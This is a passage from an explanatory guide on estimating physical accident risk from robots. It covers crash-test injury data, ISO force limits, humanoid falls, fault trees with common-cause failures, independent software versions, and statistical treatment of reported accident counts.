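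Paez-Granados and Billard measured impacts at speeds closer to a delivery robot's. At a Swiss car-crash facility, they ran a wheeled robot on rails into two dummies the size of a small child (15 kg) and an average man (81.5 kg). The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

| Impact | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg robot: serious injury | Very low | Very low | 14% |
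| Child's chest, 60 kg robot: serious injury | Not significant | Not significant | 32% |
| Child's chest, 133 kg robot: serious injury | Not significant | Not significant | 51% |
| Man's shin, 133 kg robot: fracture | 8% | 15% | 33% |

The 60 kg test at 3.1 m/s matches the invented robot hitting a child at top speed as the child walks towards it. Ten such blows to the chest a year would cause about three serious injuries, more than the 2.2 hospital injuries the company expects from all its accidents. The assumption of one hospital injury in 50 contacts is therefore plausible only if the robots usually brake before contact and seldom hit small children.

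The percentages are rough. Nobody has enough data on injured children to fit a curve for them, so Paez-Granados and Billard scaled adult data down to child size. Each figure also rests on at most three tests, and small differences in measurement have large effects on the estimated risk. The lighter robot compressed the child's chest by 23.4 mm and the heavier one by 27.6 mm, and that 18% difference raised the estimate from 32% to 51%.

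The estimates at low speeds look too high. They imply that a push at 1 m/s would break one adult shin in 13, yet supermarket trolleys bump into people at similar speeds and rarely break a shin. The robot had a hard nylon front and, at 133 kg, was heavier than most trolleys, but the risk curve for shins may have the same defect as the one for cars. The simulations also predict that a robot touching a small child's head at 0.15 m/s would cause concussion, which is hard to believe because children walk into furniture at several times that speed and seldom get concussion.

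The most worrying result is how hard the dummies' heads hit the concrete when they fell after the impact. In 7 of the 14 child tests, and in one of the three in which the adult dummy fell, the head hit hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. The robot's speed made little difference. However, a dummy cannot recover its balance or put out its hands, so these tests show how dangerous a fall is but not how often a push causes one. If a slow nudge knocked over one elderly pedestrian in 20, and a quarter of those falls needed hospital treatment, one nudge in 80 would put somebody in hospital, even if the nudge itself were harmless.

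### Force limits for robots that work beside people

Factories increasingly use collaborative robots, which work next to people without a fence. Some of these robots are allowed to touch a worker if the contact stays within limits on force and on pressure, which is the force per square centimetre. IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm, explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and the force limits for large or padded surfaces. The limits also differ between clamping, when the person cannot move away, and free impact, when the robot only pushes the body part aside.

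The limits first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. It treats any unintended contact as a hazard, allows no injuries, and sets limits based on the onset of pain for 29 points on the body. In 2025, ISO moved this material into ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. Part 2 now contains the limit values.

Part 2 does not apply to the invented delivery fleet, because its scope excludes service robots, consumer products, the hazards of robots mounted on mobile platforms, and places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A delivery company can use the limits as a guide, but it has to check whether they suit the people its robots will meet on the pavement.

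Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) measured such limits in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They tested 28 points on the body with 112 volunteers, though not every volunteer took every test. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pressed a small block or disc into the skin at 1 mm per second until the volunteer felt slight pain and released the pressure with a switch. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same point repeatedly, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow, and none were injured.

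From about 29,000 measurements, Behrens and colleagues proposed new limits. These are some of them for blunt contact, in newtons (10 newtons is roughly the weight of a litre of water):

| Body part | Clamping | Free impact |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 | 90 |
| Breastbone | 80 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 60 | 90 |
| Palm | 150 | 330 |
| Shin | 150 | 260 |

Behrens and colleagues followed ISO's convention and set each limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds they measured, so three quarters of people like those tested would already feel pain at the limit. The limits protect better against injury, since early studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain starts.

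ISO's older pressure limits, which came from a study of 100 people by Melia and colleagues, may be much too high. When Behrens and colleagues repeated the procedure on 11 volunteers, the earlier values were nearly three times as high as theirs on average, and almost seven times for the abdomen. Eleven people is a small group, but *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) also found that pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066. A 2024 trial with 37 people, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, attributes the large differences between studies to differing contact conditions.

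The volunteers were also hardier than the people a delivery robot meets. Behrens and colleagues tested only healthy people aged 16 to 67, and *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 Korean men. Neither study included small children, people over 67 or people with relevant illnesses. The proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male, yet the men's threshold for blunt clamping on the breastbone was about 1.9 times the women's. Doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle as too dangerous, so its proposed limit is the temple's limit multiplied by 1.2.

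These limits would be strict on a pavement. In the crash tests, the 60 kg robot hit the child's chest at 3.1 m/s with a peak force of about 1,260 newtons, more than 11 times the 110 newtons proposed for an adult's breastbone. Peak force is roughly proportional to speed, so the robot would have to slow to about 0.27 m/s to meet the adult limit. The same tests found no significant risk of serious chest injury at 1.5 m/s. Avoiding pain would therefore require a speed limit less than a fifth as high as avoiding only serious injury. Soft covers can narrow the gap. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations, replacing hard plastic with rubber cut the peak acceleration of a child's head by up to 82%.

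### Humanoids: stop or fall

Cutting the power is a sensible response to most malfunctions of a wheeled robot, because it stays upright if its brakes work. But a two-legged humanoid needs its motors to balance. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức explains that switching them off after a collision can make the robot fall over, while leaving them on lets it keep moving with considerable energy if its software is wrong.

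A robot's fall can be serious even if it was standing still. A hypothetical humanoid that weighs 60 kg, stands 1.7 metres tall and falls like a rigid pole releases about 500 joules, four times the energy of the delivery robot at full speed. When its head has dropped to 1 metre, about the height of a three-year-old, the head is moving at 4.5 m/s, well above the speed of the fastest crash test. A real humanoid would partly fold at the knees and hips, which would change both figures.

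Leaving the power on can be just as bad. A Unitree H1 humanoid moved erratically during a test and stopped only after a complete power shutdown, according to OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an automatically generated summary. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) records that a five-year-old girl lost four teeth when a humanoid kicked her during a martial arts show. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) lists 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids, including 18 falls onto a person and 25 blows from an arm, torso or leg. The list omits hours of operation, so it cannot give a rate, but it suggests that neither falls nor blows are negligible.

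Engineers have begun to measure humanoid falls, mainly to protect the robots. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports real falls by a PM01 humanoid after slips, power cuts and collisions with obstacles. Soft protectors reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 square centimetres. Ten megapascals (1,000 newtons per square centimetre) is about twice the highest pressure that Behrens and colleagues propose for any body part. But the robot hit the ground, and a human body would yield more, so the result cannot be converted into a chance of injury.

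*SafeFall* (2025) tested software that takes over when a humanoid is about to fall. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the software cut the peak force between robot and ground by 68% compared with leaving the normal walking software on. It does this partly by twisting the body and stretching out an arm to absorb the impact. That protects the robot's head and hands, but the outstretched arm could hit a bystander who was out of reach while the robot was standing. To estimate harm to people, engineers would have to repeat such falls with a crash-test dummy beside the robot.

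Until they do, an analyst can at least use distance. A 1.7-metre robot that topples without taking a step can hardly reach anyone more than about 2 metres away, even with an arm outstretched, so cutting the power is usually safer when everyone is farther away than that. When someone is closer, the analyst needs two values of hᵢ(s) for each situation, one with the power cut and one with it left on. The analyst also needs to know how often people stand that close, which will be most of the time for a humanoid that hands things to people.

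## Estimate how often parts and safety circuits fail

The formula for the accident rate also needs mᵢ, the chance that the robot malfunctions in each type of situation. For hardware faults, engineers can calculate mᵢ by listing the parts, finding out how often each one fails, and working out how often those failures combine to make the robot dangerous.

### Draw a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with an unwanted event and breaks it down into the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate joins them when all must occur.

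Suppose the invented delivery robot can stop for a person in two ways. In channel A, a laser scanner detects the person and a safety controller switches off the motors. In channel B, a camera detects the person and the main computer applies a brake. Either channel is enough. This is the tree, with invented failure rates per million hours:

- Robot does not stop for a person (AND)
  - Channel A fails (OR)
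    - Laser scanner: 6
    - Safety controller: 1
    - Motor switch: 3
  - Channel B fails (OR)
    - Camera: 5
    - Main computer: 3
    - Brake: 2

These rates count only dangerous failures that no automatic check detects. They include a brake that no longer grips, which goes unnoticed until somebody tests it or steps in front of the robot, but not a brake that jams on, because that stops the robot. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) counts failures the same way for safety equipment in the oil and gas industry. Engineers take the rates from maintenance records, manufacturers' certificates or handbooks such as PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021), which compiles operating experience.

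The engineer adds the rates at an OR gate. Channels A and B each fail 6 + 1 + 3 = 10 times per million hours, or once in 100,000 hours.

At an AND gate, the engineer multiplies the probabilities of failure within a given period. Suppose the company tests both channels every 100 hours and repairs any that have failed. Each channel then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing between two tests. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both fail between the same two tests is one in a million, which is equivalent to once every 100 million hours. The rate at which both fail is λ² × T, where λ is the failure rate of one channel and T is the time between tests.

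The fleet operates for 2 million hours a year, so it would have 0.02 such double failures a year, or one every 50 years. With only one channel, it would have 20 failures a year.

### Failure rates and performance levels

Safety standards sort failure rates into bands. ISO 13849, which covers machine controls, has performance levels from a (least reliable) to e (most reliable). IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL). Both use the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

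| Dangerous failures per million hours | Performance level | SIL | Failures a year in the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | a | None | 20 to 200 |
| 3 to 10 | b | 1 | 6 to 20 |
| 1 to 3 | c | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| 0.1 to 1 | d | 2 | 0.2 to 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | e | 3 | 0.02 to 0.2 |

A level applies to one safety function, such as the emergency stop, not to the whole robot. It doesn't measure how often people get hurt, because a dangerous failure causes an accident only if somebody is in the way before the company discovers the failure.

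The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for an industrial robot's safety functions and a design in which no single fault disables any of them. The 2025 edition sets a default level for each function instead. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is d for both the protective stop, which sensors and other protective devices trigger, and the function that limits the robot's speed to 250 mm per second. The emergency stop needs only c, presumably because it is a backup that a person has to operate. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only b. A designer can choose a different level, but only after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

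The European Union published references to the new edition in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so EU authorities now presume that a robot built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Part 1 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes the invented delivery fleet, like Part 2, but the company could still use level d as a benchmark, which would allow its fleet up to two dangerous failures of the protective stop a year.

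The new edition also allows a single channel, without redundancy, if it has fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices explains that, according to the tables in ISO 13849, a channel can reach that figure with self-tests that detect 90% of dangerous failures and an average of 62 years between such failures. He argues that modern electronics can be far more reliable than older mechanical parts, and that in complex technology, design errors are a bigger concern than random breakdowns.

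Analog Devices has a commercial interest in this change, which he expects to make new kinds of sensor easier to use in robots. But he is right that a second channel does not guarantee a low failure rate, because one cause can disable both.

### Causes that disable both channels

The figure of one double failure in 100 million hours leaves out failures with a shared cause, such as rain getting into both sensor housings or a technician misaligning the scanner and the camera during the same service.

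The usual way to include such causes is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too. The rate of double failures becomes

βλ + ((1 − β)λ)² × T

The first term is the rate of shared failures, and the second is the rate at which both channels fail separately between the same two tests. If β is 2%, the first term is 0.2 per million hours and the second is just under 0.01. The total is about 21 times the rate for independent channels, although 98% of each channel's failures are independent.

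| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Double failures per million hours | Double failures a year in the invented fleet | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.02 | e |
| 2% | 0.21 | 0.42 | d |
| 5% | 0.51 | 1.0 | d |
| 15% | 1.5 | 3.0 | c |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | a |

The same parts can therefore fall in band e or band c, depending on a number that engineers often guess. At 5%, the two channels together are already less reliable than the standard's limit for a single channel.

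Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, reports that many industrial plants use a β between 1% and 5%. Hauge and colleagues found much higher values when they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and shared ones. They suggest a β of 15% for gas and fire detectors, up from 7% in the industry's handbook, and 20% for fire dampers, up from 5%.

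Even these values are lower than the raw shares of dangerous failures that belonged to a shared-cause event. For gas detectors, that share was 27% (20 of 74). An event that disables a few detectors out of hundreds may not disable both members of a given pair, which could explain some of the difference. The installations also varied greatly, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment.

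The β for gas detectors on an oil platform is a poor guide to the β for a delivery robot, which could be higher or lower. It is sensible to calculate the rate for several values of β, as in the table, and to use 2% only if the company's own repair records support it.

An engineer who knows nothing about β can still use the worst case in the table's bottom row. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do this for a car that estimates its distance to an obstacle several times as it approaches. Successive images look alike, so an error in one estimate makes an error in the next more likely. They therefore use the smallest of the individual chances of error as an upper limit on the chance that every estimate is wrong, rather than multiplying the chances together. That limit holds however the errors are related, but adding more estimates of equal reliability does not lower it.

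### From double failures to malfunctions

The rate of double failures still has to be converted into mᵢ, the chance of malfunction in an encounter. If a shared cause disables both channels at a random moment, the robot operates for an average of 50 hours before the next test. With β at 2%, the robots would spend this fraction of their time unable to stop:

0.2 per million hours × 50 hours = 1 in 100,000

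This equals the chance of malfunction in the first table of invented figures for people who walk past in plain view. Failures of the stopping channels could therefore account for all of the roughly 200 malfunctions a year in those encounters. But these malfunctions would come in bursts. About two years in three would pass without a double failure, and when one occurred, one robot would meet about 500 people while unable to stop. This assumes that nobody notices the problem before the next test, which is pessimistic, because the first person the robot bumped into would probably report it.

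More frequent testing helps mainly by reducing the time a robot operates after both channels have failed. If the company tests every 10 hours instead of every 100, that time falls from an average of 50 hours to 5, so the chance of malfunction in an encounter falls by a factor of ten. The rate of double failures falls only from 0.21 to 0.20 per million hours, because the shared causes occur just as often.

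### Can independently written programs protect against errors?

Software fails because of programming errors rather than wear. An error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular input arrives. One proposed protection is to have several people write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, a majority of them will seldom fail on the same input.

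Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for part of a simple missile defence system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. This produced 27 versions, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million.

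Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the versions failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with fewer than one expected. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only zero. The shared mistakes occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

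Redundancy still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 tests in a million, and two versions chosen at random failed together on about 13. A pair was therefore about 54 times as reliable as a single version, compared with about 1,900 times if the versions had failed independently. When one version failed, the chance that the other failed too was about 1.8%, close to the β of 2% in the robot example.

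The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of the voting method attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it. The 1.8% may well be specific to this problem, but the experiment still shows that working separately does not make programmers' errors independent.

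The same caution applies to robots that learn to recognise people from examples. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, point out that the behaviour of such software depends largely on data rather than instructions. Two networks trained on the same recordings are therefore likely to miss many of the same people, even if their designs differ. If the recordings contain hardly anyone in bright yellow clothing, the second network will probably also miss people in yellow whom the first one misses.

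A company can measure how often two detection networks miss the same person by running both on the same encounters and counting how many of the people missed by the first are also missed by the second. Suppose the first misses 1,000 people and the second misses 300 of those. Adding the second network then reduces the misses by a factor of only about three, even if the second network detects 99.9% of people overall. Using different training data and different types of sensor should reduce the overlap, but the company has to check by how much.

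The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with many versions of a program, because language models have made them cheap to produce. If the same model writes every version, the versions may share even more mistakes than the ones written by 27 students did.

### Validating each half of a driverless car separately

Mobileye, an Israeli driverless-car technology company, bases part of its safety case on the independence of two sensing subsystems. One perceives the road with cameras alone, and the other uses radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that engineers can validate each one separately with far less driving than the combined system would need. Gleirscher notes that Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have also calculated the chance of sensing mistakes with three redundant sensor systems.

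Testing the two subsystems separately saves test time, as it did for the car's three sensors, but the saving here is larger. If each subsystem makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will err in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours of testing without a joint error, while testing each subsystem would take tens of thousands of hours.

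However, somebody also has to demonstrate that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, made this argument about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

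In the car example, if 2% of each subsystem's errors coincide with an error in the other, joint errors occur once in 500,000 hours, 200 times as often as multiplying the two error rates implies. Testers would need to run both subsystems together for about 1.5 million hours to show that joint errors are no more frequent than that, and for 300 million hours to show that they are as rare as once in 100 million hours. Validating the subsystems separately was supposed to avoid those 300 million hours of testing.

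The case for treating errors as independent is stronger for Mobileye than for voting programs, because cameras and radar work on different physical principles. Darkness, for example, hampers a camera but not a radar. Still, both could miss a child who is mostly hidden behind a parked van, and both are useless if the software that combines their results is wrong. Testing the subsystems separately is a good way to find their errors. It also sets an upper limit on joint errors, which cannot be more frequent than the errors of the better subsystem. But it does not justify multiplying the two error rates, because the subsystems can fail together.

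### What a fault tree leaves out

A fault tree can include only failures that somebody has thought of, and calculating a probability from it requires a rate for each one. Handbooks give failure rates for parts such as brakes and detectors, but they cannot give one for a design insufficiency because it doesn't involve a failed part.

An engineer could add a branch to the delivery robot's tree for the case in which both channels work but neither recognises the person in time, but a single hourly rate for that branch would be valid only for one mixture of situations. It is similarly hard to assign a rate to programming errors. ISO 13849 deals with them mainly through requirements for how engineers specify, write and test safety software. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, describes these requirements. Following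 them should reduce errors, but it does not show how many remain.

The tree can omit far more malfunctions than it includes. In the invented fleet, the robots malfunction in one of every 100 doorway encounters, or 200 times a year. Failures of the stopping channels account for malfunctions in one of every 100,000 doorway encounters, or 0.2 a year, so a stopping circuit that never failed would still leave 199.8 malfunctions a year.

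## Count the frequent accidents

A fault tree leaves out malfunctions that nobody foresaw, but a count of accidents includes the ones those malfunctions cause. If accidents are frequent enough, a company can get the accident rate directly from the count, without estimating each term of the formula.

In one year, the invented delivery fleet operates for 2 million hours, and the company receives 24 reports of a robot touching somebody, or 12 per million hours. The company had predicted 182 contacts a year, or 91 per million hours, from the invented figures in the earlier table. Either the robots are more than seven times as safe as the company calculated, or people do not report most contacts.

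### Define the event and the exposure

The choice of what to count can change the result by a factor of two or more. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched insurance claims for workplace injuries using keywords such as "robot" and "driverless", and found 2,399 claims. Three reviewers read each one and found that 1,076 involved a robot. But many of these injuries had nothing to do with a robot's movements. About 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. An object or machine struck the worker or trapped part of the body in only 445 claims (41%). In 202 claims, the robot had no power.

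Counts of deaths vary too. Winfield and colleagues cite a NIOSH figure of 61 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2015. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), also from NIOSH, reports only 41 over a period two years longer. Layne read the description of every death found by his keyword search and excluded those in which a robot played no part, such as those whose descriptions mentioned robots only as part of the victim's usual job. That check may explain much of the difference.

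The analyst should record the cause separately from the event. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, distinguishes control errors and mechanical failures from human error and unauthorised access, but one accident can fall into several categories. In one OSHA example, a worker was servicing a robot when a colleague accidentally switched on the power, and the robot struck the worker's hand. OSHA lists the failure to lock the power off as a possible cause, but also notes that switching on the power should not make a robot move. Someone filling in a form with room for only one cause might choose either human error or bad design, so the form should allow both.

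The measure of exposure has to match the accidents being counted. The invented company's 1,000 robots operate for only 2 million of the 8.76 million robot-hours in a year. Dividing 24 contacts by the larger figure would give 2.7 per million hours instead of 12. The company could also divide by encounters, and 24 contacts in 20 million encounters is 1.2 per million. That rate is more useful for predicting contacts in a busier district, where a robot meets more people per hour.

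Workplace injury rates are usually calculated per worker. OSHA, for instance, publishes the number of severe injuries from all causes per 100,000 full-time workers. Employers can use such rates to compare industries, but not to measure how dangerous a robot is. If a factory doubles its robots and keeps the same staff, robot injuries per worker could double while injuries per robot-hour stay the same.

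### Put an interval around the count

Even if the danger never changes, the fleet will have more contacts in some years than in others. The usual model for this variation is the Poisson distribution. Imagine dividing the 2 million hours into a huge number of short intervals, each with the same tiny chance of a contact, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance of exactly n contacts is then

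P(n) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ / n!

where μ is the expected number. If μ is 24, the chance of exactly 24 contacts is only 8%, and in about 95% of years the number will be between 15 and 33.

The company has the opposite problem, since it knows the count and wants μ. The exact 95% interval runs between two values of μ:

- At the lower limit, a count of 24 or more would have a 2.5% chance. This value is 15.4.
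- At the upper limit, a count of 24 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. This value is 35.7.

Dividing both limits by 2 million hours gives an interval of about 8 to 18 contacts per million hours. For any count n above zero, a spreadsheet can calculate the limits from the chi-squared distribution. The lower limit is half the 2.5% point with 2n degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point with 2n + 2. The method is called exact because it uses the Poisson formula itself instead of a bell-curve approximation, which is poor for small counts.

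| Contacts counted | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 24 | 15.4 to 35.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 362 to 441 | 1.2 |

For large counts, halving the relative width of the interval takes about four times as many contacts.

The interval is too narrow if contacts come in clusters or the rate changes. The Ohio claims averaged 54 a year. Under a Poisson model with a constant rate, about 19 years in 20 would have between 40 and 68 claims, but the yearly totals ranged from 29 to 90. Some of that spread comes from a 51% decline in claims over the period. Suresh and colleagues fitted the trend with a negative binomial model, which allows more variation than the Poisson.

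A delivery fleet could have the same problem. One robot with a misaligned scanner might bump six people in an afternoon, and those contacts would give less information about the fleet than six contacts by different robots. The company can check for this by dividing the variance of the monthly counts by their mean. The ratio should be about 1 for a Poisson process. If it is 2, the company can treat its 24 contacts in 2 million hours as if they were 12 independent contacts in 1 million hours. The rate is still 12 per million hours, but the interval widens to about 6 to 21.

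### Correct for accidents that nobody reported

The interval accounts only for chance. If most contacts go unreported, the true rate can be far outside it, and collecting more reports of the same kind will only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

Suresh and colleagues give several reasons why their 1,076 claims are an undercount. The state system insures only about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. The keyword search may have missed some accidents. Some workers do not file a claim because they fear retaliation, cannot afford to lose working time or do not understand the system. If an analyst knew the share that survives each step, the correction would be

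true count = recorded count ÷ (share covered × share found × share filed)

Correcting only for coverage raises the figure from 1,076 to about 1,600. The corrected figure is probably still too low, because most very large employers insure themselves, and robots are common in large plants. In Layne's data, at least 71% of the deaths occurred at employers with more than 100 workers.

The deaths are a rough check on coverage. Layne counted six in Ohio in 26 years, which implies about 4.6 in 20 years, or 3.1 among the two-thirds of workers whom the state insures. The claims include only one. When 3.1 deaths are expected, the Poisson probability of one or none is 19%, so incomplete coverage and luck could together explain the difference.

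A company whose robots carry sensors can measure under-reporting more directly. Suppose the invented company searches a year of bumper data, checks each signal against video and confirms 120 contacts. These include 16 of the 24 contacts that people reported, so the sensors detected two-thirds of the reported contacts. If they detected the same share of all contacts, the total is 120 ÷ ⅔ = 180, or 90 per million hours. The original prediction of 91 was about right, and the robots were no safer than expected.

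Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some, then count how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. With only 24 reports to check the sensors against, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 84%, which puts the total between about 140 and 270.

The method also assumes that a contact's chance of triggering the sensors does not depend on whether someone reports it. But a hard contact is more likely both to trigger the sensors and to make somebody complain. The sensors therefore detect a larger share of reported contacts than of unreported ones, which makes the estimated total too low. Doing the calculation separately for light and hard contacts reduces this error.

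### Factories

Researchers have counted robot accidents in factories for decades, but they have rarely counted the hours the robots operated. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen searched the severe-injury reports that American employers send to OSHA when a worker loses an eye, has an amputation or is admitted to hospital. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (2021), Lee, Shin and Lim analysed accidents in South Korea, nearly all in manufacturing. Winfield and colleagues summarise a Finnish study of severe accidents.

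| Record | Period | Count | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | None |
| US severe injuries (Sanders and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | None |
| Ohio claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | None |
| South Korean accidents (Lee and colleagues) | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | None |
| Finnish severe accidents | 1989–2006 | 25 accidents, 3 fatal | About 6,000 robots |

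Only the Finnish figures allow even a rough estimate of the rate. If Finland had 6,000 robots throughout those 18 years, or 108,000 robot-years, the rate was 2.3 severe accidents per 10,000 robot-years, with an interval of 1.5 to 3.4. Finland presumably had fewer robots in 1989, which would raise the rate, but the study also counted accidents with other manipulators, so the rate for robots alone would be lower.

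Trends in accident counts are hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, such as the number of robots in use. American deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first half of Layne's period and 22 in the second. Over roughly the same years, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If the number of robots in American factories also grew several times over, deaths per robot fell a great deal. Lee and colleagues report that South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but they compare counts, so the difference may only reflect a larger number of robots in South Korea.

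The Ohio claims also show how quickly the counts fall with severity:

| Outcome in Ohio, 2001–2020 | Claims at least this bad |
|---|---|
| Any claim | 1,076 |
| At least eight days off work | 159 |
| Permanent total disability or death | 7 |
| Death | 1 |

Chance alone puts the expected number of claims between about 1,010 and 1,140, but the expected number of deaths anywhere between 0.03 and 5.6.

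None of these records gives a clear figure for the share of accidents caused by malfunctions. Many of the accidents happened during non-routine work. At least 24 of the 41 deaths Layne counted (59%) occurred during maintenance. In South Korea, 43% of the accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The remaining 46% happened during operation, but mostly in abnormal tasks such as removing an object without properly stopping the robot.

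Layne had details of the maintenance task for 17 deaths, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Under the rule applied to the deaths of Williams and Urada, these 12 (29% of the 41 deaths) count as accidents from malfunction if the worker was there because of a malfunction. Whether the other 29 deaths count is unclear. In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, but that can also happen when a robot is following its program correctly.

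One of OSHA's examples shows how difficult it can be to classify an accident. A service worker cleaned a dirty sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then signalled the robot to resume its program, and the robot hit him. The robot moved as programmed, but the worker might not have needed to clean the sensor if it had worked when dirty. An investigator would have to find out whether the makers meant the robot to stop when the sensor got dirty.

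Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 South Korean accidents (64%) directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, and the rest to unsafe conditions. Malfunctions may have caused more or less than the remaining 36%. A worker who reaches into a running robot to free a jammed part is behaving unsafely, but the jam may be a malfunction. Unsafe conditions can also include a missing guard around a robot that works properly.

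It is unclear whether the robots malfunctioned in the American severe injuries. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and sensors that can detect individual hands and feet. As with the die-casting death, whether a robot without such sensors malfunctioned depends on whether its makers meant people to be within reach.

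Most Ohio claims describe the accident in only one to three sentences. In 33% of claims, Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot had power, and in 55% they could not tell whether it was in a cage. The 19% of claims with an unpowered robot are unlikely to involve a malfunction, but the rest may or may not involve one.

Some accidents clearly involve no malfunction. At Tesla's factory in Texas, witnesses said, a robot that moves aluminium parts pinned an engineer and dug its claws into his back and arm, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. An official report found that somebody had forgotten to switch off one of three robots. Nothing in that account suggests that the robot departed from its program.

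### Warehouses

Mobile robots injure people differently from fixed arms. Their 23 accidents in the American severe-injury reports caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. In Ohio, 64 claims (6%) involved mobile robots. In one, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

Only four Ohio claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities together. This does not show that warehouse robots are safe, because the largest warehouse companies may insure themselves and so not appear in the data.

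Robots can also change the number of injuries without touching anyone. They take over heavy lifting, but they may also make people work faster or repeat the same movement more often. Overexertion accounts for 222 of the Ohio claims, including strains from loading and unloading parts during normal work with a robot.

EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) reports that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers is associated with 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. If the robots caused the whole drop, each would prevent about nine injuries a year. That seems too many for one machine, so the figure probably also reflects other changes in the places that bought robots. Suresh and colleagues cite research in developing countries that found injuries rose in the first years after companies introduced robots and fell later.

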